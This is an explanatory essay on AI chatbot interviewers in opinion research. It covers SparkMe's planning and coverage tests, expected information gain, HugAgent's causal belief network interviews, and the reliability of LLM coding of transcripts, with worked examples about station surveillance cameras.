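SparkMe judges coverage by checking whether the answers describe a situation, a task, an action and a result, a scheme that comes from job interviews. The scheme suits stories about work, but someone who opposes cameras on principle may have no task or result to report, so a study of contested views would need a different definition of coverage.

### What SparkMe's tests found

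In the first test, SparkMe and four older systems interviewed 200 simulated workers, with Qwen3-30B used for both the interviewers and the workers. SparkMe reached an average coverage of 0.977 within 38 turns, and the system from the German seminar pilot came second with 0.930. SparkMe's utility peaked at 1.017, against 0.882 for MimiTalk, the two-model system from 2025. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-mini, three of the older systems covered slightly more of the guide than SparkMe (0.988 to 0.995, against 0.977), although SparkMe still had the highest utility.

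Without the planner, or with no weight on emergent subtopics, SparkMe found fewer emergent subtopics but got through the guide faster. Planning further ahead made little difference, because one or two questions usually covered a subtopic and the made-up replies beyond that point added mostly noise.

The utility comparison favours SparkMe, because nobody designed the older systems to maximise this formula. The scoring procedure also found no emergent subtopics in any of the older systems' interviews. At least one of these simulated workers probably raised something outside the guide, so the definition of an emergent subtopic may be too strict or may happen to match what SparkMe's planner looks for.

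The second test used 70 real workers from seven professions. SparkMe interviewed half of them and MimiTalk the other half. On five-point scales, the workers rated SparkMe higher for coverage (4.37 against 3.14), depth (4.06 against 3.09) and adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). They found the two systems about equally clear and comfortable to talk to. Workers also rated the emergent insights from their peers' interviews, and gave SparkMe's an average of 4.14 for relevance and 2.62 for surprise. *SparkMe* reports a very large advantage over MimiTalk on these measures, but MimiTalk got the minimum score of 1 throughout because the procedure had extracted no insights from its interviews.

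Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research then read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system produced them. They rated SparkMe higher for responding to what people said (4.00 against 2.95) and for probing (3.85 against 2.70), although their scores for individual transcripts agreed only weakly. They rated MimiTalk higher for letting respondents frame their own answers (4.20 against 3.75), but that difference could be due to chance. Experts also commented that some of SparkMe's questions were wordy, had several parts or were heavily framed.

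An excerpt from a simulated interview suggests how planning might cause heavy framing. The planner predicted that a lawyer would describe using AI to "stress-test" assumptions. In its next real question, the interviewer invited the simulated lawyer to think of AI as a "stress test" for legal reasoning. The lawyer replied, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". A researcher who read only the answer would probably credit the lawyer with the idea. This would be a serious fault on a contested question, because a phrase like "being watched" could pass from the planner's prediction into a respondent's stated reasons in the same way.

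### Expected information gain

Another way to score a question is by how much its answer should reduce the interviewer's uncertainty. Suppose the interviewer knows that someone opposes cameras and considers three possible reasons: privacy (probability 0.5), cost (0.25) and distrust of the police (0.25). For now, assume that the person holds exactly one of them.

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over all the possibilities. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Here the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

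The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(*x*) = H[*p*(*θ*)] − E[H[*p*(*θ* | *y*; *x*)]]

In this formula, *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *θ* the unknown ground, and E the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. The table compares two yes-or-no questions, assuming people answer them perfectly.

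| Question | After "yes" | After "no" | Average left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it about privacy?" | 0 bits (probability 0.5) | 1 bit (probability 0.5) | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| "Is it about cost?" | 0 bits (probability 0.25) | 0.92 bits (probability 0.75) | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |

The interviewer should therefore ask about privacy first. After a "no" to the cost question, privacy would be twice as likely as distrust of the police, so slightly less than one bit of uncertainty would remain.

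Real answers are less reliable. The same gain can also be written as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the ground were known:

EIG(*x*) = H[*p*(*y*; *x*)] − E[H[*p*(*y* | *θ*; *x*)]]

If the privacy question is so vague that one person in ten gives the wrong answer, its gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and a clear question about cost becomes the better choice. A question about someone's favourite ice cream gains nothing, even though the answer is unpredictable, because knowing the ground would not make the answer easier to predict.

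The measure goes back to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) notes. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, applied it to language models. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The model lists possible hypotheses. The software discards those that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight.
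2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis, and the software computes the expected gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer.

The researchers tested it mainly on the game 20 Questions, with another copy of the model or a different model answering. GPT-4o identified the right animal in 45% of games when simply prompted to ask informative questions, and in 93% with the full method. Across six models and three categories of targets, the average improvement was 37.4 percentage points.

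In one comparison, GPT-4o was given the same kind of candidate questions but relied on its own judgment instead of the calculation, picking the question it rated most informative. It identified 70% of the animals this way, so the calculation accounted for a good part of the improvement. Newer models may need the calculation less.

The advantage was smaller when the task was to learn film fans' tastes from five questions, which is closer to an interview. The 200 fans were also simulated, so neither test shows how the method works with real people.

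### Reasons that are not on the list

Suppose the person at the station opposes the cameras because the night guard lost their job, and answers "no" to both the privacy question and the cost question. The only ground left on the list is distrust of the police, which now has a probability of 1. The entropy is zero, so no further question can reduce it. The interviewer is certain of the wrong reason because the formula only measures uncertainty among the grounds already on the list.

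One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. If it has a probability of 0.2 and the other options have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, two "no" answers would leave distrust of the police and "something else" equally likely. That is one bit of uncertainty, which would give the interviewer a reason to continue. It still couldn't work out what an open question might reveal, because it can't assign probabilities to answers it hasn't thought of. SparkMe's bonus for emergent subtopics is a cruder approach, but it does at least reward unexpected topics.

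Choudhury and colleagues reduce the problem by having the model generate new hypotheses as the conversation proceeds, so the guard might appear in a later batch. The list is still limited to what the model can generate, and they found that models tend to concentrate on a few possibilities. This matters less in 20 Questions, where the target is a familiar animal, object or celebrity. A private distinction, such as the one between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration, is much harder to guess.

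It is also unrealistic to assume that each person has a single ground for their view. If Zaller and Feldman are right, most people hold several considerations at once, so answering "yes" to privacy doesn't rule out cost as another ground. Three grounds that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. The formula still works in principle, but the model has to estimate far more probabilities, and errors in those estimates affect which question looks best.

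A more basic problem is that an interviewer that maximises information gain over a fixed list ends up asking closed-ended questions, as a questionnaire does. The best question in the example is "Is your main reason privacy, cost or distrust of the police?", which would gain the full 1.5 bits. It also suggests themes to the respondent, which Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt forbids.

Information gain is probably more useful later in an interview, once open questions have brought out the person's own reasons. The interviewer could then use it to find out which reason matters most, or could ask about missing links in a causal belief network, a diagram of which factors the person thinks increase or decrease others.

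### When to stop

Jacobsen and colleagues let respondents decide when to move on by typing "goodbye". This respects people's time, but 15 of the 64 said the questions became repetitive, and two found it hard to know when to stop. They propose three automatic rules for future systems: stop when the answers meet a set standard of quality, when the conversation as a whole no longer produces anything new, or when the answers get shorter, vaguer or more repetitive.

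The third rule is the easiest to program, but it treats everyone who writes briefly as tired. Some people have little to say about cameras, and that is worth knowing. Comparing each person's latest answers with their earlier ones would be fairer than using the same minimum length for everybody.

Hasegawa and colleagues instead have their interviewer ask questions for 17 to 20 turns. Within that range, a module judges whether it has enough information to stop. The narrow range makes interviews similar in length, but someone with a single strong objection to cameras would still have to go through at least 17 turns.

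A rule based on information gain would end the interview when no available question is expected to yield much information. In the camera example, this would happen as soon as the person says "yes" to privacy. Most interviewers would continue, because they would want to know what the person fears, from whom, and whether anything would change their mind. The rule makes sense only if the listed hypotheses are as detailed as the answers the researcher wants.

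SparkMe stops when its agenda has no planned or emergent subtopics left. But the planner keeps adding emergent ones, so a respondent who raises a new theme in every answer could face a very long interview. A limit on the number of questions or a button that lets the respondent finish at any time would prevent this.

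## The two-phase interview: finding a person's key ideas, then linking them

An interviewer can build its list of ideas from the respondent's own words, whereas slots, planned subtopics and lists of possible reasons mostly come from the researcher or the model. It first looks for anchor concepts, the ideas that recur or play a central part in the answers, and then asks how these ideas affect each other and the person's stance. The result is a causal belief network, in which an arrow from one idea to another means the person thinks the first raises or lowers the second.

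Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT, Northeastern, Brown and McGill, built an interviewer that works this way for *HugAgent*. They wanted to test whether language models can predict how a particular person reasons, so they needed records of real people reasoning. The interviewer ran on GPT-4, with Qwen as an open alternative, and asked people in the United States about surveillance cameras, universal healthcare and upzoning (allowing taller or denser housing in a neighbourhood). The team first posted the paper in October 2025 and published it at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in 2026 (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026).

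### What the software keeps track of

The software maintains three records during the interview:

- The causal belief network contains ideas and arrows. Each arrow has a direction and a sign, plus or minus, and may also have a strength. At the start, the network contains only the person's stance.
- The node queue holds candidates, ideas that the respondent has mentioned but that may not matter much. An idea joins the queue when it first comes up.
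- The question list holds guiding questions and follow-ups that are waiting for their turn.

The software finds candidate ideas by searching the answers for noun phrases and for phrases that express a cause. It adds a candidate to the network if the respondent keeps mentioning it or sounds confident about it. An idea in the network then becomes an anchor if it appears in several answers or is central to the respondent's causal explanation.

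The interview itself is a loop:

1. The respondent answers a question.
2. The software updates the network and the queue.
3. It generates new questions from both and adds them to the question list.
4. It selects the next question from the list and asks it.

Each idea and arrow has a reference to the answers that support it, so a researcher who doubts an arrow can look up what the person said.

Respondents can move on to a question already on the list while the software processes their last answer. This avoids the delays of other systems with several components, but the next question may not take that answer into account.

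### The switch at three anchors

In the first phase, the software may only ask people to say more about ideas they have mentioned. Once there are three anchors, it moves to the second phase and starts asking about causes and effects. It waits because questions about relationships make little sense with so few ideas to relate.

From then on, it chooses questions by priority, starting at the top of this table.

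| Priority | When it applies | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connect an idea to the stance | An anchor has no outgoing arrow and no connection to the stance | "How does *anchor* affect your support for *stance*? Positive or negative? How strong?" |
| 2. Discover ideas and causes | Always in the first phase; in the second, for the anchor with the fewest incoming arrows | First phase: "Tell me more about *concept*." Second phase: "What factors influence *anchor*? Positive or negative?" |
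| 3. Measure a relationship | An arrow lacks a sign or strength, or a pattern in the network is incomplete | "How strong is the relationship between *A* and *B*? Positive or negative?" |
| 4. Fill gaps at the end | Three or fewer questions remain and there are too few candidates | "Anything else important we have not discussed?" |

The interview ends when at least one of three conditions holds:

- No new anchors are emerging.
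- The person's reasoning has settled into the same few patterns, which the team calls motifs. A motif is a small piece of causal reasoning, such as "more density, more traffic, less support".
- The information gain has fallen below a threshold. Here this means that further answers would hardly change the stances the network predicts.

The fourth priority depends on how many questions remain, so there must be a limit on the number of questions, although the listed conditions don't include one.

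Two of the paper's appendices give inconsistent descriptions of the switch from finding ideas to linking them. In one, the switch is irreversible. In the other, the system alternates between the two activities until a stopping condition holds. The descriptions partly overlap, because asking what influences an anchor can also bring up new ideas in the second phase. But if the switch is irreversible, the system never asks the person to "tell me more" about an idea that first comes up after it.

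The paper's sample interview fits the irreversible version, but one example isn't enough to confirm it. Questions about effects begin at question 11, and no open questions about a new idea follow. The team released the program as trace-your-thinking under an open licence. Researchers who want to reuse the method should check which rule the code follows, because the code determines what respondents experience.

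### An interview about cameras, from first answer to diagram

The procedure might work as follows for the person who objected to the cameras at the station. The answers are invented, and the example assumes that an idea becomes an anchor when the person mentions it a second time.

The network starts with one idea, support for cameras. The person first answers that the cameras feel wrong and that the night guard is gone, so "feels wrong" and "night guard" go into the queue.

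The software asks the person to say more about the night guard. The person replies that they felt safe with the guard there and that now they are just being watched. Because the guard has come up twice, the software makes it the first anchor. It then adds "feeling safe" and "being watched" to the queue and draws a plus arrow from the guard to feeling safe.

Next, it asks about being watched. The person says they don't know who looks at the pictures, and that being watched by a stranger isn't the same as feeling safe. Both ideas have now come up twice, which brings the number of anchors to three, so the second phase begins.

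Feeling safe and being watched still have no outgoing arrows, so the first priority applies to both. The person says that being watched strongly lowers their support, and that they would mind cameras less if they felt safe at night. When the software then looks for causes, the person says that the station let the guard go because cameras were cheaper, and that being watched would bother them less if only station staff could see the recordings.

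The finished network has six ideas and five arrows:

```
more cameras --(-)--> night guard --(+)--> feeling safe --(+)--> support for cameras
access limits --(-)--> being watched --(-)--> support for cameras
```

Multiplying the signs along a path gives its overall effect. The upper path, which runs through the guard, has one minus, so more cameras lower this person's support along that path. The lower path has two minuses, which multiply to a plus, so access limits raise support.

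The team also wants to use such networks to simulate changes. Suppose the town promises to keep the night guard whatever happens. Cameras would no longer affect the guard's job, so the program would fix "night guard" at "present" and delete the arrow leading into it. It would then update feeling safe, followed by support. The objection to being watched would remain.

In the example, the person was never asked what "feels wrong" meant, even though it was their first description of the problem, because the phrase never left the queue.

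### How strong is a link?

Li, Mo and colleagues give each arrow from idea *i* to idea *j* a number:

*P*(*vⱼ* | *vᵢ*) = σ(*w*₁ · *s*causal + *w*₂ · *s*linguistic + *w*₃ · *s*motif)

The first score reflects how explicitly the person stated a cause, the second how confident the model is in the structure it found, and the third how well the link matches motifs from earlier interviews. The weights *w* set how much each score counts. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

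The scores in this table are invented, and all weights are 1.

| Case | Causal | Linguistic | Motif | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit but unusual link | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| The same statement, but a common link | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| No evidence at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The highest possible scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

A link with no evidence gets 0.5, so the number is not a calibrated probability. If it were, about half of the links scored 0.5 would be real. Adding a negative constant inside the brackets would help. A constant of −1.5, for example, would give 0.18 for no evidence and 0.82 for full evidence. To calibrate the scores, the team would still have to fit the weights to links that respondents had confirmed or denied.

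The motif score is a stranger choice for a study of individual reasoning, because when two people state a link equally clearly, the one who reasons like earlier respondents gets the higher score. The loss of the night guard would probably score lower than privacy for this reason alone.

The number also measures evidence, which is easy to confuse with the size of an effect. Causal Map (2025), whose software analyses causal claims in text, warns that there can be strong evidence for a weak link. For example, someone may state very clearly that the guard made a small difference. HugAgent's data format records the two separately, giving each arrow a confidence score and a value from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of the influence.

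### The questionnaire before the interview

Everyone in the study first filled in a questionnaire, and the team later invited some of them to the chatbot interview. Both phases of questioning, discovery and linking, took place within that interview.

The camera questionnaire asks respondents to rate their support from 1 to 10 and asks about their experiences with surveillance. Respondents then rate twelve possible reasons from 1 to 5, including privacy, crime prevention and misuse of power. Finally, they consider three changes: a policy that reduces crime but leads to some false arrests, a 48-hour limit on storing recordings, and control by the local community. After each one, they again rate their support and three to five of the reasons.

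Because everyone rates the same reasons, researchers can compare people with each other and check each interview against the ratings. If someone gives privacy a 5 but their network doesn't contain it, the interview may have missed something important. The scenarios test particular arrows. The person at the station should become more favourable if they believe the town will delete recordings after 48 hours. If their rating doesn't change, researchers should recheck the arrow from being watched to support.

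The night guard is unlikely to be among twelve standard reasons, so the ratings probably can't test that part of the network. The ratings in the housing questionnaire also can't confirm the sign of an arrow, because respondents rate how much a factor matters regardless of whether it counts for or against the policy.

The check is also not fully independent, because someone who has just rated privacy, crime and misuse of power is more likely to think of them in the interview. Earlier questions changed answers in much the same way in the survey experiments on communist reporters and Nicaragua. A researcher could test this by giving half the respondents the interview first.

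### How 54 people remained

More than 120 people took part, and the team kept 54, fewer than 45%. They excluded participants for any of four reasons:

- They kept giving nearly identical answers.
- They mostly challenged the task itself and said little about the topic.
- Their answers were too short or too few.
- Their network had fewer than five different ideas.

Most of the 54 participants contributed interviews on more than one topic. The team paid participants over $8,350, or more than $150 for each person they kept.

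These exclusions make sense for a benchmark, since a model can't learn much about someone's reasoning from three short answers. But they make it hard to judge how well the procedure would work in a general survey. The fourth rule removes both people whose interviews failed to produce a useful network and people who really have only one or two reasons. If many people's views on policy are thin, as Converse thought, a study that excludes these people will make the public look more thoughtful than it is.

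The first two rules may also hide faults in the interviewer. People might repeat themselves because the questions are repetitive, or challenge the task because a question makes no sense.

### What the sample interview reveals

The paper includes one full 27-question interview about upzoning, with a respondent it describes as simulated or anonymised. The respondent, a homeowner, strongly opposes upzoning and expects it to bring in poorer residents and more crime. The interview shows several weaknesses of the design.

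The team says the interview should open with a single guiding question and that all later questions should come from the answers. Yet the first ten questions read like a prepared list, covering topics such as affordability, transport, the environment and equity. The respondent had not mentioned the environment and says they don't care about it. They do have a strong opinion on equity, and in question 26 the interviewer returns to it as one of the respondent's ideas, although the interviewer brought it up.

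From question 11 on, the interviewer asks 17 questions about effects. Fifteen ask how a named idea affects support for upzoning, and the other two ask more generally what influences support or upzoning policies. None asks how two of the respondent's reasons affect each other. This is expected, because the interviewer gives priority to new ideas that aren't yet connected to the stance. The resulting diagram may show many ideas linked to the stance but few linked to each other. The respondent's reasoning is more of a chain, from cheaper housing to poorer residents to crime, and the software has to recover that chain from remarks they volunteered.

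Some of the phrases the interviewer treats as key ideas are not really ideas. The respondent says in passing that newcomers should be considerate because it's "basic human decency", and ten questions later the interviewer asks how strongly basic human decency is connected to support for upzoning. It also asks about the effect of "Negative Effect", a phrase that probably came from its own earlier questions. The respondent tries to answer, saying "it's called 'Negative Effect' because it affects people in a bad way".

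Respondents also get impatient. When the interviewer treats safety and crime rates as separate ideas and asks about both, one respondent replies, "That's what I've been talking about this entire conversation".

A subtler problem is that the questions can be unclear about whose support is meant. The design refers to "your support", but the sample questions ask about "Support for Upzoning", and the respondent often answers about other people, saying, for instance, that low-income people would of course support low-income housing. If the software records this as a plus arrow to the respondent's own stance, it gets their view backwards.

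### Early anchors and presumed links

Switching phases at three anchors gives a lot of weight to whatever comes to mind first. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from the considerations they have thought about recently, three early anchors may reflect last night's news. The first phase then reinforces them. When the software asks someone to say more about the night guard, they will almost certainly mention the guard again, and repeated mentions are one reason the software promotes an idea to an anchor, so an idea can become an anchor because the interviewer asked about it.

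It would be safer to ask "what else matters to you here?" at least once before the switch, and to count only unprompted mentions. Researchers could also rerun the promotion step on finished transcripts with a threshold of four or five anchors and see how much the networks change.

Questions about links have a similar problem. "How does *A* affect your support? Positive or negative?" presumes that *A* has an effect and offers no option for "none", so polite respondents will usually pick a direction. The team used such wording because the benchmark needs short answers that a program can score as positive or negative. The interviews with the 54 participants yielded 356 such answers. For research on what people believe, it would be better to ask first whether the two things are related, and only then about direction and strength.

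A researcher could estimate how often people report spurious links by asking everyone about a pair of ideas that hardly anyone would connect. If a third of respondents report an effect anyway, many of the other links are doubtful too.

Li, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that people may simplify, rationalise or revise their explanations during the interview. Respondents can reread and edit all their answers before submitting, which probably corrects some misunderstandings. Showing them the diagram as well would let them delete arrows they don't recognise.

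### Causes that run in both directions

HugAgent's networks are directed acyclic graphs, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025), a precursor by the same group, used the same format. The lack of loops makes simulation simple, because the program can start with a change and work through its effects in order.

But people do describe causal loops. Someone might say that the station feels unsafe because it is empty at night, and it is empty because people feel unsafe there. A network without loops can include only one of these two links. If the software keeps the link from emptiness to fear, the diagram implies that reassuring people would not bring more of them to the station, which is the opposite of what the person believes.

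One way around this is to date each idea, so that fear this year leads to an empty station next year, which leads to more fear the year after. This keeps the arrows from forming a circle, but it makes the diagram larger, and respondents rarely say how long each step takes. A simpler solution is to keep loops in the record of what people said and remove them only for simulation.

### Maps made after the interview

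Researchers drew such diagrams long before language models. *Structure of Decision* (1976), edited by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, contains "cognitive maps" of political leaders' beliefs, drawn largely from documents and records of meetings. The maps use points for concepts and plus or minus arrows for causal claims, much as HugAgent does. They contain very few loops, which offers some support for leaving loops out. Loops may also be rare because people arguing for a policy in a meeting tend to present causes in a straight line.

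This work grew into causal mapping, which evaluators now use to study how people think a programme or problem works. The online guide *Causal Mapping* says a link from X to Y means that someone believes X influences Y, and it advises against the method for people with limited data or those who want precise models. A network with numerical strengths from a single interview is ambitious by that standard.

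In a study that Causal Map summarises, Powell, Cabral and Mishan combined causal mapping with Qualia, an AI interviewer that ran on OpenAI's models. In each of September, October and November 2023, they invited about 50 online workers to discuss the main problems facing the United States and the reasons for them. The interviews lasted up to 19 minutes. Qualia asked follow-up questions and returned to earlier answers, but did not build a network during the interview.

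GPT-4 searched the transcripts for causal claims only after the interviews. It had to supply an exact quotation for each claim, and the researchers rejected any claim whose quotation did not match the text. They also told it to ignore hypothetical links, such as "if we had X we would get Z". Other software then grouped similar labels. The final map used 11 broad factors and covered just over 40% of the claims. Economic stress was the most central factor, and its main causes were government policy and Covid-19.

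In a quality check, 35% of the coded claims lost at least one point. The researchers considered the coding good enough for a rough picture but not for high-stakes evaluations.

Drawing the map after the interview has a clear advantage for contested questions, because no half-finished diagram influences what the interviewer asks. Researchers can also recode the same transcripts under different rules. But they can't go back to the respondent. If someone mentions the night guard and feeling safe but never connects them, HugAgent can ask about the connection, while an evaluator reading the transcript has to leave it out or guess.

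The evaluators' map also allows loops. In 46 sources, one aspect of economic stress caused another, which appears on the map as an arrow from economic stress back to itself. Some of these loops occur because the labels are broad enough that separate events, such as losing a job and failing to pay the rent, both count as economic stress. HugAgent would have to keep these events as two ideas or lose the link between them.

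HugAgent draws one network per person, whereas the evaluators pooled everyone's claims into one map. A pooled map can contain a chain of reasoning that nobody holds, for example if one person says that cameras put guards out of work and another says that guards make stations safer. To find out how common a whole chain is, researchers have to check that the same person stated every link.

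## Turning transcripts into data, and how reliable the result is

Before researchers can count how many people hold a reason or chain of reasons, they have to code the transcripts, which means sorting passages into categories. One person says of the station cameras "you never know who's looking", and another says "it's creepy". A coder might file both under "being watched", or decide that "creepy" is too vague to count. A study of a thousand interviews involves thousands of such decisions, which affect the results.

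### From transcript to table

Coding usually takes four steps:

1. Cut the transcript into units. A unit can be a sentence, an answer or the whole interview. Short units are easier to label, but "it feels wrong" means little without the answer before it.
2. Build the categories, either from the interview guide or by reading a sample of transcripts. Each category needs a written definition and a rule for borderline cases, such as whether a joke about Big Brother counts as "being watched".
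3. Label every unit.
4. Ask people to label some of the same units without seeing the first set of labels, and compare.

A language model can do much of the first three steps. Geiecke and Jaravel use one in two ways. The first is to get ideas for categories. They have a model summarise every interview, then give all the summaries to another copy and ask it about themes and surprises. With 68 interviews about education and careers, this took less than ten seconds. They don't use these answers for measurement, because the models of the time counted poorly and gave somewhat different answers when asked again.

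In a study of meaning in life, researchers measured how common each theme was by giving the model one full transcript and one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the respondent mentions pets as a major source of meaning. The model also had to justify each answer in a sentence, which brought its labels closer to those of human coders. With 24 themes and 211 interviews, this took over 5,000 questions. Pets were a major source of meaning for 17% of respondents, the same share as spiritual and religious practice. A researcher writing a closed-ended question could easily have left pets out.

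*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 1,058 chatbot interviews with US adults about AI and the economy. The model extracted relevant quotations, sorted them into broad themes that the researchers chose, found narrower themes within each, and assigned every quotation to one of these. Two researchers then checked each theme, along with three random quotations, to make sure the model had not invented the quotations.

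The software then ranks themes by the number of quotations. This is a problem if the researcher wants to know how many people share a worry, because someone who brings up job losses five times can count five times. Counting each person once per theme would fix this.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who label at random will still agree fairly often, especially about a rare category, where both will usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

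κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders read 100 interviews about cameras and decide whether each respondent gives a certain reason.

| | "Being watched" | "Loss of the night guard" |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders answer yes | 42 | 1 |
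| Only the first answers yes | 8 | 4 |
| Only the second answers yes | 8 | 4 |
| Both answer no | 42 | 91 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.16 |

For the night guard, each coder answers "yes" 5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%. The observed 92% is barely better than that. At least one coder found the night guard in nine interviews, but both did in only one. A researcher who reported only the percentages would think the rarer reason was coded more reliably.

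Geiecke and Jaravel compared their model's coding with that of two research assistants who worked independently. The correlation between the model and the humans was 84% of the correlation between the two humans, which is easy to misread as 84% agreement. If the two humans' codes had a correlation of 0.70, for example, the model's correlation with them would be about 0.59.

A model's coding can correlate well with a human coder's and still give the wrong totals. Suppose a human coder finds a reason in 20 of 100 interviews, and the model finds it in the same 20 plus 10 others. The correlation is 0.76, but the model overstates how common the reason is by half. Researchers who want to publish percentages should therefore compare the totals as well.

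### Good labels, poor estimates

Austin and colleagues used GPT-4o to code their December 2024 interviews about immigration and tariffs. They first separated supporters, opponents and neutral respondents. They then gave the model all the interviews from each group and asked it to identify the major reasons and rate how common each was, as high, medium or low.

They repeated this about a hundred times for each group because the output varied. The lists ranged from one reason to sixteen, with a median of seven, so the choice of list affects how many reasons a respondent can appear to have.

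After choosing a set of categories, the researchers had GPT-4o go through the interviews one at a time, pick the reasons that applied and supply a quotation for each. This produced 4,327 labels. About 90% of the quotations matched the transcript exactly. The researchers inspected the rest by hand and found that the model had shortened them or corrected their spelling and grammar, but had not invented any.

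The researchers then checked a random sample of 300 labels. They judged 235 definitely correct, 44 correct but open to dispute, 16 unclear and 4 wrong. (These add up to 299.) Even if every unclear label was wrong, the error rate would be about 7%.

This check can't reveal reasons the model missed. If 50 people mention crime and the model labels 40 of them, all 40 labels are correct but the count is a fifth too low. The checkers also saw the model's label and chosen quotation, which made it easier to agree with the model than if they had coded the interview from scratch. To find missed reasons, someone has to read whole transcripts, including those with no labels.

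The model was much worse at rating how common each reason was. The table shows one randomly chosen list, for people who supported a legal way to stay and had answered the closed-ended item before the interview. The last column gives the share of interviews in which the model later found each reason.

| Reason | Model's rating from reading all interviews together | Share when labelled one by one |
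|---|---|---|
| Economic contribution | High | 43.7% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| Lack of a criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |
| Long-term residence | Medium | 14.1% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 6.7% |
| A better legalisation process | Low | 13.8% |
| Security vetting | Low | Never used |

The most common reason was rated "medium", while family concerns were rated "high" even though they were slightly less common than a reason rated "low". Security vetting probably went unused because it overlapped with the lack of a criminal record.

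The shares in the last column, which Austin and colleagues call "actual" prevalence, are counted from GPT-4o's own labels, so they include its mistakes and omissions. They are still far more trustworthy than the ratings because a reader can trace each one to particular people and quotations. A researcher who asks a chatbot to summarise a thousand interviews and then writes that "most respondents" worried about something is relying on the weaker method. Newer models may estimate better, but counting is easy enough that there is little reason to rely on their estimates.

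### Four different questions about reliability

Agreement between coders is only one part of reliability, because two coders can agree perfectly on how to code an answer that the respondent would not repeat a week later. The table lists four separate questions about reliability and some of the tests done so far.

| Question | Tests |
|---|---|
| Would another coder assign the same labels? | Geiecke and Jaravel compared a model with human coders; Austin and colleagues checked a sample of labels |
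| Would the same person answer alike later? | Li and colleagues questioned 13 HugAgent participants again after 14 days |
| Would another run or another model conduct a similar interview? | Austin and colleagues compared the wording of questions across groups |
| Does the transcript predict anything outside itself? | Li and colleagues predicted questionnaire answers; Chopra and Haaland predicted later financial behaviour |

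The weakest evidence is on whether the AI interviewer would conduct a similar interview if it were run again. Austin and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in the interviewer's questions and compared groups using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical and larger the more they differ. They got 0.81 and concluded that the interviews were consistent.

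That number is hard to interpret because the measure has no upper limit and ignores word order. The most frequent words included "can", "think", "share" and "elaborate", which an interviewer could use just as easily to ask about the night guard as about privacy. All the groups also used the same platform and the same instructions for follow-up questions, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of switching models.

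The better way to test whether the interviewer affects the answers is to assign respondents at random to two models, code all the transcripts in the same way, and compare how often each reason comes up. If 30% of one group and 15% of the other mention cost, and the groups are large, the difference is probably due to the interviewers. Interviewing the same person twice would be a more direct test, but people remember the first interview.

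### The same people two weeks later

The HugAgent retest addresses test-retest reliability, the extent to which a person gives the same answers when asked again. Of the 54 participants, 18 completed the retest, and Li and colleagues kept 13 after checking that their demographic details were consistent.

When asked again whether a factor raises or lowers their support for a policy, people gave the same answer 84.8% of the time. Their ratings after a hypothetical change, such as a 48-hour limit on storing camera recordings, matched 85.7% of the time. But ratings counted as matching if they were within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale, so someone who gave an 8 the first time and a 6 on the retest would count as consistent.

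Some of the agreement on the first kind of answer is also due to chance. In the full dataset, about 66% of answers were the more common one. If that split held in both rounds of the retest, people would agree with themselves about 55% of the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.66. That is respectable reliability for contested questions, but clearly lower than a reader would assume from 85% agreement.

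The 13 people are also unlikely to be typical. Li and colleagues had already excluded participants with short answers or few ideas, and people who return for a second session are probably more conscientious than those who don't. The figure could be quite a bit lower in the general public, where Converse found so many unstable answers. The retest also compares only structured answers, so it doesn't show whether the night guard would come up again in a new interview.

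### Predicting a person's answers from a transcript

HugAgent gives a language model part of someone's interview and two prediction tasks. One is to infer how the person thinks a factor affects their support. In the paper's example, a respondent says that people will oppose a camera system they can't trust, and the model must work out whether more reliable technology would raise or lower support. This task is close to reading comprehension, although the researchers hid the answers being predicted.

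The other task is to predict the person's ratings after a hypothetical change. These "changes of view" are only what people say they would think, since nobody observed whether they changed their minds after a real policy change.

The table shows some of the results, using models from 2025 or earlier.

| Predictor | Stated views | Ratings after a hypothetical change |
|---|---|---|
| The people themselves, 14 days later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
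| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-plus (July 2025) | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Guessing at random | 51.9% | 43.1% |

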